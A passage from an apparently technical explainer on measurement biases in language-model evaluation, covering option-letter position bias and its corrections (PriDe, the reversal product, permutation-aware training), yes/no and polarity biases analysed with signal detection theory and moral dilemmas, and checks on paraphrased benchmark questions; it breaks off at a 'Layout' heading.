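Zheng and colleagues designed a correction called PriDe, for "debiasing with prior estimation", which needs few extra queries. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is a preference for that letter (the option-symbol prior) multiplied by the model's belief in the option standing there:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter } i) \;\propto\; P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter } i)\times P_{\text{belief}}(\text{option at } i)$$

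Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which the evaluator averages over the rotations. Every option stands at letter $i$ exactly once, so the beliefs add the same amount to every letter's average. Any remaining difference between the letters must come from the prior. The procedure is as follows:

1. Pick a small sample of items, typically 5%, and ask each one in all $K$ rotations.
2. For each sampled item, take the geometric mean of each letter's $K$ probabilities and rescale the results so that they add up to one.
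3. Average these values over the sampled items to get the estimated prior.
4. Ask each remaining item once, divide each letter's probability by that letter's prior, and choose the letter with the largest result.

For the sampled items, the evaluator already has every rotation and simply averages the probabilities that each option received.

Suppose the estimated prior is 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each other letter. On a new item, the model gives 0.45 to A, 0.35 to B and 0.10 to each of the others, so its uncorrected answer is A. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 1.125 for A and 1.75 for B, so the corrected answer is B. If the model had given 0.80 to A, the answer would still be A after correction.

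In Zheng and colleagues' tests, PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers, and the new answer was usually one of the model's original top two. This fits the evidence that letter preference mainly affects the answer when options are nearly tied. The estimated prior was stable whether it was based on 2% or 20% of the items. A prior estimated in one subject worked reasonably well in others, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different.

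The third step is the weakest part of the method because it replaces the model's letter preference on each question with an average. If that preference varies between questions, the correction will be too strong for some and too weak for others.

### Multiplying an order by its reversal

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, proposed a correction that doesn't require estimating a letter preference. The evaluator asks each question in its original order and again with the options reversed, multiplies each option's probabilities from the two orders, and picks the option with the largest product. Ok and colleagues call this the reversal product.

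In the lettered chest-pain question, acid reflux is at A and heart disease is at B. Suppose a model gives acid reflux 0.60 and heart disease 0.30. In the reversed list, acid reflux is at D and gets 0.20, while heart disease is at C and gets 0.50. Multiplying the two values for each option gives 0.12 for acid reflux and 0.15 for heart disease, so the combined answer is heart disease, although the original order alone gives acid reflux.

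Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, the only one of their six models for which they had token probabilities. Its answers in the two orders differed on 28.8% of MMLU questions. The product raised accuracy on six benchmarks by 2.3 to 4.6 points compared with the average of the two orders.

They also tried dividing each letter's probability by how often the model had chosen that letter on about 200 validation questions. This raised accuracy by 9.6 points on MathQA, a set of five-option maths problems, compared with 3.3 points for the product. But GPT-3.5's accuracy rose only from 12.8%, well below the 20% expected from guessing, to 22.4%. Starting that far below chance suggests another problem, such as replies without a usable letter, so the gain is weak evidence for the correction.

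Reversing the options cancels only some kinds of letter preference. It swaps A with D and B with C, so each option appears under both letters in its pair. If a model's preference falls steadily from A to D, every option gets the same total and the bias cancels. A preference for A alone doesn't cancel, because it helps the first option in the original order and the last option in the reversed order, giving both an advantage over the middle two.

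Ok and colleagues checked this by adding artificial letter preferences to the models' scores on MMLU. A front-to-back preference changed none of the product's answers, but a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones remained almost in full. PriDe largely removed both. On four-option benchmarks, the part of a model's own letter preference that reversal does not cancel has, on average, about half the standard deviation of the full preference.

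### How the corrections compare

Ok and colleagues compared the two corrections on their 41 open models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used the 10 of their 12 benchmarks that have more than two options, because reversing two options is the same as rotating them. They estimated PriDe's prior on 5% of the items and scored every method on the rest, using the first-token readout.

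| | No correction | PriDe | Reversal product | PriDe, then reversal product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in flip rate | – | 0% | −42% | −42% |
| Change in positional skew | – | −32% | −24% | −37% |
| Accuracy gap between best and worst letter | 16.7 points | 9.6 points | 8.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Model pairs whose ranking depends on the order | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Change in accuracy | – | +0.5 points | +2.8 points | +2.9 points |
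| Change in items with the same wrong answer in every rotation | – | +0.3 points | +6.2 points | +6.6 points |

The first two rows are average proportional changes, converted from the logarithms that Ok and colleagues report. The "accuracy gap" row shows results from repeating the test in which every correct answer is moved to one letter.

PriDe and the reversal product narrow the accuracy gap by similar amounts, and both lower RStd from 0.064 to 0.036. Neither measure shows that the reversal product makes many unstable answers stable, while PriDe mostly changes which options the model picks when its answers are unstable.

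On average, PriDe doesn't reduce the share of model pairs that swap places in the rankings between rotations. The flip rate, which PriDe leaves unchanged, also explains this result. Two models can swap places only if at least one model's accuracy changes, and a model's accuracies in two rotations can't differ by more than its flip rate, since only items whose answers flip can be right in one rotation and wrong in the other.

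With PriDe, 3.5% of items stop flipping and 2.7% start, so the overall flip rate barely changes. With the reversal product, 15.9% stop and 0.9% start. A simpler correction, which divides by the average probability the model gives each letter, also cuts the skew (by 39%) much more than the flip rate (by 3%), so this pattern doesn't depend on how PriDe estimates the prior.

To check that PriDe removes a real letter preference, Ok and colleagues shuffled the estimated prior's values among the letters before dividing by it. In this test, which also included the two-option benchmarks, dividing by the correct prior lowered the skew by 36%, while dividing by the shuffled one raised it by 34% and reduced accuracy. The benefit therefore depends on matching each letter with its own estimate.

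The reversal product makes many answers consistent, but about two in five of the items that stop flipping settle on a wrong option (last row of the table). This is the main reason for caution about the method. In nine out of ten of these cases, the wrong option was already the model's most frequent choice across the rotations and their reversals. For about two in five of the items that settle on a wrong option, the model had also been wrong in every rotation before the correction, switching between wrong options.

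So the product mostly doesn't create new errors. Some questions that the model got right only in some orders become wrong in every order, but enough others become right in every order that overall accuracy rises. An evaluator who treats consistency as a sign of knowledge would still be misled more often after the correction than before it. The problem is especially clear with a majority vote over a fixed set of orders. The vote gives the same answer whatever order the evaluator starts from, so its flip rate is zero by definition, however many of its answers are wrong.

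### Costs and closed models

The corrections need different numbers of queries, and most of them also need token probabilities:

| Method | Queries per item, 4 options | Queries per item, 10 options | Token probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe, prior from 5% of items | 1.15 | 1.45 | yes |
| Reversal product | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Majority vote over rotations | 4 | 10 | no |
| Averaging probabilities over all orders | 24 | 3,628,800 | yes |

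These are the query counts for producing one corrected answer. Measuring the flip rate takes $K$ queries per item, and measuring the flip rate that remains after the reversal product takes $2K$, because each rotation needs its own reversal.

When a company withholds token probabilities, an evaluator can estimate them by sampling. Zheng and colleagues drew 100 replies from gpt-3.5-turbo and used the share that chose each letter. Sampling is affordable when a reply is a single letter, but for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before answering, it would usually cost more than voting over the rotations.

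For models that return only text, Wei and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation. The evaluator first finds the letter that the model chooses most often on the validation questions. On a new question, the evaluator accepts any other letter as the answer. If the model chooses that most common letter, the evaluator asks again with the options reversed and accepts the second answer.

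The method raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Llama-2-70B on ARC-Challenge and by 1.1 points for GPT-3.5 on MMLU, but all six models lost accuracy on WinoGrande, which has two options per question. PaLM 2 lost 5.8 points there. The method can fail, for example, when a model always answers A, because the second query then always selects the option that was last in the original order, which replaces one arbitrary choice with another. Llama-2-7B was close to this extreme, since reversing the options changed its answer on every WinoGrande question.

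Ok and colleagues tested the corrections only on open models, but an appendix gives flip rates and skews on MMLU for the three closed models whose answers they compared across repeated calls:

| Model | Flip rate | Positional skew | Standard deviation of letter shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 3.6% | 0.019 | 0.0007 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 11.6% | 0.026 | 0.0030 |
| gpt-6-luna | 34.2% | 0.011 | 0.0038 |

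A statistical test found no significant letter preference in any of the three. But the test is conservative, and only about 19 of the 535 items flipped for gpt-6.1-sol, so it could have missed a modest preference.

These flip rates include random variation, so Ok and colleagues don't compare them with those of the open models, whose readout gives the same answer every time for the same prompt. gpt-6.1-sol and gpt-5.6-terra changed their answers about as often when the options stayed in the same order, so a letter correction would probably help little on these questions. Asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer might help more.

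### Training a model to ignore the order

Developers can train the model to be consistent instead of correcting each answer. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed PriDe, did this with three open models in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*. Their method is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

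During training, the model answers each four-option question in five orders: the four rotations and a full reversal. A response gets +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. It gets another +1 if it picks the option the model chose most often across the five orders, and −1 if it doesn't. The procedure then compares each response's score with the average over the five orders, so being right in one favourable order counts for less if the model fails in the others.

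This scoring can also reward consistent mistakes. If the model's most frequent choice is wrong, a response that picks it scores −1 + 1 = 0, and a response that picks the correct option scores +1 − 1 = 0. Apart from small adjustments for length and format, the scoring therefore does not favor the right answer on questions the model usually gets wrong.

To measure the effect, the researchers asked each test question with its options in all 24 orders and calculated the share of answers that matched the most frequent one. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and on TinyMMLU, a small subset of MMLU.

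| Llama-3.1-8B | GPQA | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 40.0% | 68.9% |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 53.9% | 74.3% |
| Trained, direct answer | 54.1% | 77.9% |
| Trained, with reasoning | 57.2% | 81.9% |

For this model, the paper mainly compares the first row with the last, which mixes the effects of training and reasoning. On GPQA, asking the untrained model to reason accounts for 13.9 of the 17.2 points gained. Reinforcement learning without the consistency features reached 55.6% on GPQA and 77.9% on TinyMMLU, so those features added 1.6 and 4.0 points.

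The researchers included PriDe for comparison, and its effects on the same measure were uneven. For Qwen3-32B, agreement rose from 59.9% to 73.1% on GPQA but fell from 86.0% to 84.1% on TinyMMLU. The GPQA gain does not necessarily contradict Ok and colleagues' finding that PriDe barely changes the flip rate. Agreement can rise while an item still flips at least once, and their figure is an average over many models and benchmarks, which can include large changes in both directions.

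Once trained, a model needs only one query per question, which makes this approach attractive for a system that will answer millions of questions. Training on all 24 orders instead of five took nearly five times as much computation and raised the share of TinyMMLU questions with a correct majority answer from 75% to 77%. Because training changes the model, an evaluator who wants to know how an existing model performs still has to vary the order of the options or correct the model's answers.

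## Bias in yes/no questions: answer word, position and verdict

The two answers to a constructed yes/no question differ in more than content, even though they have no letters to shuffle. They are different words, the prompt usually prints "yes" first, and "yes" affirms the claim in the question while "no" denies it. A model biased towards one of these features will get some questions wrong, and how much this lowers its score depends on how often the correct answer is "yes".

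### How a lean towards "yes" changes the score

Suppose a model says "yes" to 95% of true claims and to 40% of false ones, so it gets 95% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones right. If 80% of the claims in a benchmark are true, its accuracy is

$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.60 = 0.88$$

If only 20% are true, the same model scores

$$0.20 \times 0.95 + 0.80 \times 0.60 = 0.67$$

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes/no decisions, distinguishes between the ability to tell true claims from false ones and a lean towards one answer. It assumes that each claim gives the model some amount of evidence for "yes", and that these amounts follow one bell curve for true claims and another, centred lower, for false claims. The model says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

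Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. A negative $c$ means a lean towards "yes". If $H$ is the share of true claims that get a "yes" and $F$ the share of false claims that do, then

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

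where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For 95% it is 1.645 and for 40% it is −0.253, so $d'$ is about 1.90 and $c$ about −0.70.

A model with the same sensitivity and no lean would get about 83% of both the true and the false claims right, so it would score about 83% whatever the mix. The leaning model scores 5 points higher than that when 80% of the claims are true and 16 points lower when 20% are. When 80% are true, a threshold of $c = -0.73$ gives the highest accuracy, and this model's threshold is almost exactly there. A developer who looked only at accuracy on that benchmark would have no reason to remove the lean.

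The two numbers are based on the assumption that both bell curves have the same width, and they become unreliable when $H$ or $F$ is close to 0% or 100%. Accuracy per class doesn't require this assumption, and it is enough to show the problem here (95% against 60%).

### A logic test with both answers

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, built a yes/no benchmark that shows how biased current models are. Each item gives a premise and asks about a conclusion, using words such as "might", "probably" and "must". For example, given the premise that Savir must be at the party, the correct answer to "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" is "yes". If "false" replaces "true", the correct answer becomes "no". A question's polarity is whether "yes" affirms or denies the conclusion.

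The benchmark has 14,320 prompts covering ten valid patterns of inference and three invalid ones, such as inferring "probably" from "might". Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models and took the first token of each reply as the answer. They computed accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", and reported the lower figure as the competence floor. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores about 50%. Only nine models exceeded 50%.

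The table shows five of the models. The second and third columns use only the questions in plain affirmative form, and the formulas above give $d'$ and $c$ from those two columns.

| Model | "Yes" to valid conclusions | "Yes" to invalid conclusions | $d'$ | $c$ | Floor, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 2.0% | 4.05 | 0.03 | 67.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 35.2% | 2.89 | −1.07 | 64.2% |
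| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 13.0% | 2.36 | −0.06 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 11.3% | 1.65 | 0.38 | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.7% | 97.0% | 0.87 | −2.31 | 9.5% |

Qwen3-0.6B answers "yes" to nearly every question. Its overall accuracy of 54.8% could be mistaken for weak reasoning, when the model is doing almost none. Sonnet 4.6 also leans towards "yes", while GPT-5.4-mini leans towards "no", so the same correction would not work for both.

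Gemma 4 31B and Opus 4.7 show almost no bias on the plain questions. The floor would be 97.7% for Gemma and 87.0% for Opus if it used only those questions. Their official figures are much lower because of the negated questions, especially those about invalid conclusions, where the keyed answer is "yes" and Opus gives it only 24.8% of the time.

That part of the answer key is doubtful. "Savir might be at the party" doesn't imply that he probably will be there or that he probably won't. A careful reasoner could therefore answer "no" to "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?", which would be an error according to the key. The objection doesn't apply to "Is it invalid to conclude that…?", which is about the inference itself. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% on the questions about what is valid to conclude and 85% on those about what is true or false, as one would expect if the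 key were wrong, but the other strong models don't show the same pattern.

Even on the affirmative questions alone, Hasan and colleagues found that most models fail, with only 10 of 29 scoring above 50%. But the benchmark is better evidence of a fixed bias in the small models than in the strongest ones.

The benchmark also compared two ways of writing the same negation. Accuracy averaged 52.3% when questions began "Is it incorrect that…?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" and 33.6% when they used "not correct" or "not valid" instead. For Gemma 4 12B, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 13.7%, while the share of "yes" answers rose from 10% to 76%. Accuracy fell by 61 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 57 points for Opus 4.7.

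Accuracy that far below 50% suggests a different reading of the question rather than confusion. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that he'll be there?" invites agreement, and "yes" means that he will. If a model read every such question this way and otherwise matched Opus 4.7's accuracy with "incorrect" and "invalid" (78.1%), it would score 21.9% on the literal answer key, close to the 20.8% that Opus scored. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity, so the gap is more useful as evidence that benchmark writers should take care with such wording than as a measure of how badly models reason.

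They also switched off reasoning wherever a model allowed it, so the results are for quick answers. This matters most for the DeepSeek-R1 models, which were trained to reason before answering. The 32B version was 73 points more accurate on questions whose answer was "yes" than on those whose answer was "no". The smallest Qwen3 model had an 84-point gap in the same direction, while the largest was 17 points more accurate when the answer was "no".

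### Asking a moral question both ways

Moral questions have no agreed answer key, so hits and false alarms are undefined. An evaluator can still ask about the same decision in two opposite wordings. Someone who would leave a meeting to help a roommate should say "yes" to "Do you leave?" and "no" to "Do you stay?"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on questions of this kind in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The first experiment used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans, according to the abstract of the study under its other title, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. On scenarios modelled on a Reddit forum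 where users ask whether they behaved badly, reversing the question moved people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. The models leaned towards "no". Hasan and colleagues note that Braun also found a lean towards "no" in English.

The human figure helps check the wording, because people's answers should also have changed if the reversed question had subtly asked about something else. Hasan and colleagues have no human comparison, which is one reason their results for "not correct" are hard to interpret.

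A model may also answer "no" in these dilemmas because it prefers to do nothing. 404 Media reports that the four models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, and 99.25% of the time on average when it required none. People chose it about half the time in both cases. So a model that says "no" to "Do you quit the job?" may be avoiding action or favouring the word "no", and its answer to one question doesn't show which. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more everyday scenarios, where people did not show them. Cheung and her co-authors suspect that companies introduce the lean towards "no" when they fine-tune models to behave well.

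*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reuses dilemmas from this study to identify the components of the yes-no bias. Most of the dilemmas are based on historical events, and each presents a choice between an action with better overall consequences and one that follows a moral rule. Huang typically asks "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the same action, changing only the verb.

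Let $p_+$ be the share of replies that favour the better consequences when "yes" stands for that choice, and $p_-$ the share that favour them when "no" does. Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

The first number, $z$, estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always follows the moral rule) to +1 (always chooses the better consequences). The second, $b$, measures format bias, from −1 (always answers "no") to +1 (always answers "yes").

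For example, a model with $p_+ = 0.4$ and $p_- = 0.9$ says "yes" 40% of the time when asked whether it approves of an action, and "no" 90% of the time when asked whether it opposes it. The answers to the first question alone would suggest that the model leans against the action, while the answers to the second alone would suggest strong support. Together they give $z = 0.3$, a moderate lean in favour, and $b = -0.5$. The bias $b$ is negative because the model says "yes" 40% of the time to one question and 10% to the other, an average of 25%, whereas an unbiased model would average 50%.

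The stance estimate can mislead when the pull is very strong. A model that always answers "no" has $p_+ = 0$ and $p_- = 1$, so $z = 0$, the same as for a model that leans neither way. Only $b = -1$ shows that the first model's answer doesn't depend on the question.

### Separating the word from its position and its meaning

An evaluator can't tell from $b = -0.5$ alone why the model prefers "no". The model might favour the second answer, since the usual instruction, "Answer yes or no", puts "no" second. To test this, the evaluator repeats the pair with "Answer no or yes".

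Suppose the model above then gives $p_+ = 0.6$ and $p_- = 0.7$. Its stance is still 0.3, but $b$ is now −0.1. Swapping the printed order reversed the pull of position but not the pull of the word "no", so half the sum of the two values of $b$ gives the word effect, −0.3. Half their difference gives the position effect, −0.2, which is a pull towards the second answer. Statisticians call this set of four versions, two polarities in two printed orders, a 2×2 crossing.

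The word effect still combines the effect of "yes" as a particular word with the effect of its affirmative verdict, which accepts whatever the question proposes. Reordering the answers can't separate the two because "yes" is affirmative in any position.

Huang therefore had the models reply with arbitrary labels. In one prompt, the question is "Do you approve?" and the model must answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. Seven other versions swap the letters, reverse the printed order, replace "approve" with "oppose", or combine these changes. Across all eight, the affirmative verdict appears equally often with each letter, in each position and with each verb. If a model still affirms more often than it denies, it has what Huang calls verdict attachment. The method removes the words "yes" and "no" from the reply but not from the instruction.

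Arbitrary labels can themselves affect answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". The eight versions balance out any preference for either letter. Huang also repeated the test with the labels 1 and 2 and with plus and minus signs.

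### Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna

Huang ran these tests on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Most were tested at several reasoning settings, giving 23 configurations and about 1.35 million calls in total. Each call started a new conversation. The tests used 20 dilemmas, but some models refused to answer two about veterinary medicine, so the main comparisons use at most 18.

Two configurations, both without reasoning, show how differently a bias can arise. All the effects run from −1 to +1.

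| Effect | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Format pull $b$ from a yes/no polarity pair | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Word effect after balancing printed order | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Verdict attachment, replies A and B | +0.04 | +0.42 |
| Verdict attachment, replies 1 and 2 | −0.13 | +0.38 |

With ordinary yes/no questions, Sonnet 4.5 answers "yes" only about 5% of the time ($b$ = −0.91). Most of this bias is the word effect, and the rest is mainly a pull towards the second printed answer, which is also "no". When Sonnet 4.5 replies with letters, it affirms and denies about equally often but has a pull of 0.40 towards one of the two letters. Both that figure and the +0.04 in the table come from only 11 dilemmas.

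Neutrality is unlikely to explain most of Sonnet 4.5's preference for "no", because the preference nearly disappears when only the reply labels change. Answering "no" to both questions can be coherent, since a person who neither approves nor opposes an action would honestly answer that way. But that person would also choose the letter for "no" both times.

Luna shows the opposite pattern. It appears to have almost no bias when it answers a polarity pair with "yes" or "no", whether or not the order is balanced. When it answers with letters, however, it gives the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time across "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" combined.

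Luna may have two biases that cancel, one towards the word "no" and one towards affirming. If the word effect in the table is the sum of the two, the bias towards the word "no" must be about −0.45. Huang did not measure this value directly, and the calculation assumes that Luna's bias towards affirming is equally strong when it replies in words.

Luna's result depends on how the question is reworded. In a second experiment, Huang did as Cheung and her co-authors had done and rewrote the whole question instead of exchanging one verb, so that the two versions asked about taking opposite courses of action. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters and from +0.38 to +0.07 with digits, and neither lower value was distinguishable from zero. The word effect went from close to zero to −0.29.

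Random variation is unlikely to explain a shift this large. When Huang sent Luna identical prompts again after three to fourteen days, 14.4% of individual answers changed, but the average stance moved by only 0.001. The results for the rewritten questions also fit two opposing biases. Subtracting +0.13 from −0.29 gives a bias towards the word "no" of −0.42, close to the −0.45 from the first experiment. On this account, rewriting the question weakened the bias towards affirming, which had masked an almost constant bias towards "no".

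In Huang's other tests with letters and digits, some recent models share Luna's pattern. When the models answer without reasoning, verdict attachment is about +0.25 for Claude Sonnet 5 and +0.22 for GPT-5.4-mini, but at most 0.10 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. Huang retested only one strongly affected model, Luna, with fully rewritten questions, so it isn't known whether the effect in the others also depends on the verb.

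The lean towards "no" that Cheung and her co-authors reported persisted after the models of 2024. Using their original pairs of questions, Huang compared how often a model answered "no" to both questions in a pair with how often it answered "yes" to both. "No" to both was more common by 86 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5, 58 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 33 for Luna. The figure for Luna is less certain because the model's answers to one unchanged pair moved by 17 points between the two rounds of data collection.

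### Strong opinions hide the bias

A small $b$ can mean that the format has little influence, or that the model strongly favors one side of each dilemma tested. The format matters most when a model is close to a tie, as with the investment portfolios that were hard to choose between.

To measure how close, Huang needed an estimate of stance that didn't use yes/no answers. The models rated how acceptable each of the two courses of action was on numerical scales, such as 0 to 10. The stance $\theta$ is the difference between the two ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to +1. The ratings also depend somewhat on the wording. In a typical configuration, random variation between repeated prompts explained only about 10% of the spread across wordings, so averaging over repeats of the same prompt would not have removed most of that spread.

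Huang then fitted a curve that predicts the yes/no answers from $\theta$:

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

Here $m$ is the bias due to the format, in the same units as the stance, and $s$ determines how gradually the answers change with $\theta$. When $s$ is small, even a slight preference produces nearly unanimous answers.

Suppose $m = -0.3$ and $s = 0.2$. On a dilemma where the model is undecided ($\theta = 0$), the formula gives $p_+ = 0.18$ and $p_- = 0.82$, so $b$ is −0.64. On a dilemma where the model fully favours the better consequences ($\theta = 1$), $p_+$ is 0.97 and $p_-$ is nearly 1.00, so $b$ is −0.03. The format's pull is the same in both cases, but in the second the model's preference is too strong for it to change many answers.

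This distinction affects how to interpret configurations whose average bias is near zero. Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on only three dilemmas, and the fit suggests that a pull towards the word "no" and a pull towards the first answer partly cancelled each other. Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive that its susceptibility can't be determined from the data. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was near a tie on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no word effect, which Huang takes as genuine robustness. But that conclusion applies only to replies in words, since the same configuration has the verdict attachment of +0.22 when it replies with letters.

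Huang also checked whether the fitted curve could predict Haiku 4.5's answers to ten new dilemmas. It predicted a word effect of −0.44 and a position effect of −0.37, and the observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. The predictions for individual dilemmas were much worse (correlations of 0.20 and 0.39), and for position, assuming the same average as before would have worked better. The curve therefore helps explain why averages differ, but it is not much use for predicting the result for a particular question.

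### What reasoning changes

The large biases shrank when models reasoned at length. Compared with no reasoning, $b$ moved towards zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5. Sonnet 4.5's bias towards arbitrary reply labels also fell from 0.38 to about zero.

In other models, reasoning did not reduce every bias. Maximum reasoning shrank Claude Sonnet 4.6's position effect from −0.13 to −0.02 but did not clearly change its word effect. GPT-5.4-mini's $b$ rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort. Luna's $b$ stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every setting, while its verdict attachment dropped from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. An ordinary polarity test would have found no benefit from reasoning in Luna, even though its largest measured bias fell by about half.

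A model may not reason even when its reasoning setting is on. At low effort, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning tokens on 99.1% of calls, Sonnet 4.6 on 96.5% and Luna on 60.5%. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, it typically used seven. A comparison of "reasoning on" with "reasoning off" may therefore compare two sets of answers given with little or no reasoning, which an evaluator can detect by recording how many reasoning tokens the model used.

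### Correcting the bias or avoiding it

An evaluator who can see token probabilities can adjust them before picking an answer. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2025) corrects the bias this way. Hasan and colleagues describe a similar, older method by Zhao and colleagues, which measures a model's preference on an input with no content and then divides it out, much like the correction for letter preferences. However, the model's preference on real questions may differ from its preference on an empty input.

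In signal detection terms, such a correction moves the criterion and leaves sensitivity unchanged. Moving the criterion to zero for the model in the first example would raise accuracy from 67% to 83% on the benchmark with 20% true claims, but lower it from 88% to 83% on the one with 80%. Removing a bias can therefore lower the score. The correction also has to match the reply format. Luna, for example, had almost no lean when it replied in words but a large one when it replied with letters.

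Averaging over both polarities takes twice as many queries but doesn't require token probabilities. It cancels both verdict attachment and the word effect, since each pushes the answer the same way whichever verb the question uses. The neutral labels are therefore needed to identify which bias a model has, but not to estimate its stance. Averaging fails when a model gives the same answer almost every time, because it can't recover an opinion that didn't affect the replies.

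Huang also removed the fixed answers and had the models say in their own words what they would do, without using "yes", "no" or a letter. Two judge models, from two other model families, then read each response and recorded which course of action it chose. Across 21 configurations, both judges found a clear decision in 22,471 of 23,035 responses (97.5%), and they never recorded opposite decisions on these. Their 159 disagreements were all about whether a response had committed to a course of action.

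The judges were not fully independent of the tested models, since one of the two judge families shares a provider with several of them. The judges' agreement also shows only that the responses were clear. The responses matched the numerical ratings fairly closely, with a median correlation of 0.87 across configurations, which is better evidence that they reflect a stable stance. The stance calculated from balanced yes/no questions matched the written decisions equally well, so a careful evaluator can get a similar result either way.

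Free text lets a model decline to decide, whereas a forced "yes" or "no" hides its indecision. But all of this evidence comes from at most 18 well-known moral dilemmas, which may have been in the models' training data. Free-text answers to factual or medical questions might be less decisive, and the judges would then have to settle many more unclear cases.

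## Rewording and reformatting the question

When an evaluator swaps "approve" for "oppose", the correct answer should reverse. Most other edits to a question's wording should leave the answer alone. Applied to the radiator question, they might look like this:

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | Which type of energy does a radiator give off? |
| Layout | The same words, with "QUESTION" on a line above them and semicolons between the options |
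| Paraphrase | What form of energy comes from a radiator? |
| Irrelevant material | A radiator stands under a window facing the garden. Which type of energy does it give off? |
| Failed paraphrase | Which type of energy does a radiator use? |

The layout edit and the paraphrase are superficial changes. The sentence about the garden is slightly different because it adds information, but the answer is still "heat". The last row is a different question, and its answer for an electric radiator is "electrical", so a changed answer there isn't a flip.

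### Checking that the meaning is the same

Studies of rewording need thousands of paraphrases, so researchers usually have a language model write them. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used GPT-4.1-mini and then filtered its output in three steps:

1. They discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original.
2. They asked GPT-4.1-mini whether the two questions asked for exactly the same thing.
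3. They ran a smaller model that judges whether one text follows from another, and required this to hold in both directions. If a paraphrase drops a condition, the original no longer follows from it.

GPT-4.1-mini was checking its own work in the second step, so five people also compared about 1,250 pairs of questions. They agreed with the automatic verdict on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 96.9% from SimpleQA (short factual questions), 94.6% from MATH-500 (competition maths) and 92.4% from GSM8K (school maths problems).

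Each GSM8K problem had about eight paraphrases, so even a small share of bad ones could affect many problems. If every disputed paraphrase had changed the question, and these were spread at random, about half of the problems would have at least one. GPT-4.1's results varied between wordings on only 15% of the problems, so most of the disputed paraphrases can't have affected its results, but they could still account for a good part of that 15%.

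A stricter filter, which also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, supports this suspicion. With it, human agreement on GSM8K rose to about 97.7%. The share of problems on which GPT-4.1's result for the original wording differed from its most common result fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. For GPT-4.1-mini it fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, but for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B it rose slightly, from 17.7% to 18.8%. Bad paraphrases seem to explain some of the measured instability of strong models but little of the instability of weak ones.

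Other edits need different checks. For layout edits, Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, only checked that every word and number was kept. When she added irrelevant sentences, the original had to follow from the longer text but not the reverse, and a second model had to confirm that the addition didn't affect the answer. Her checks rejected 1,200 of 5,673 candidate questions, though a rejection doesn't always mean that the meaning had changed.

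### Layout

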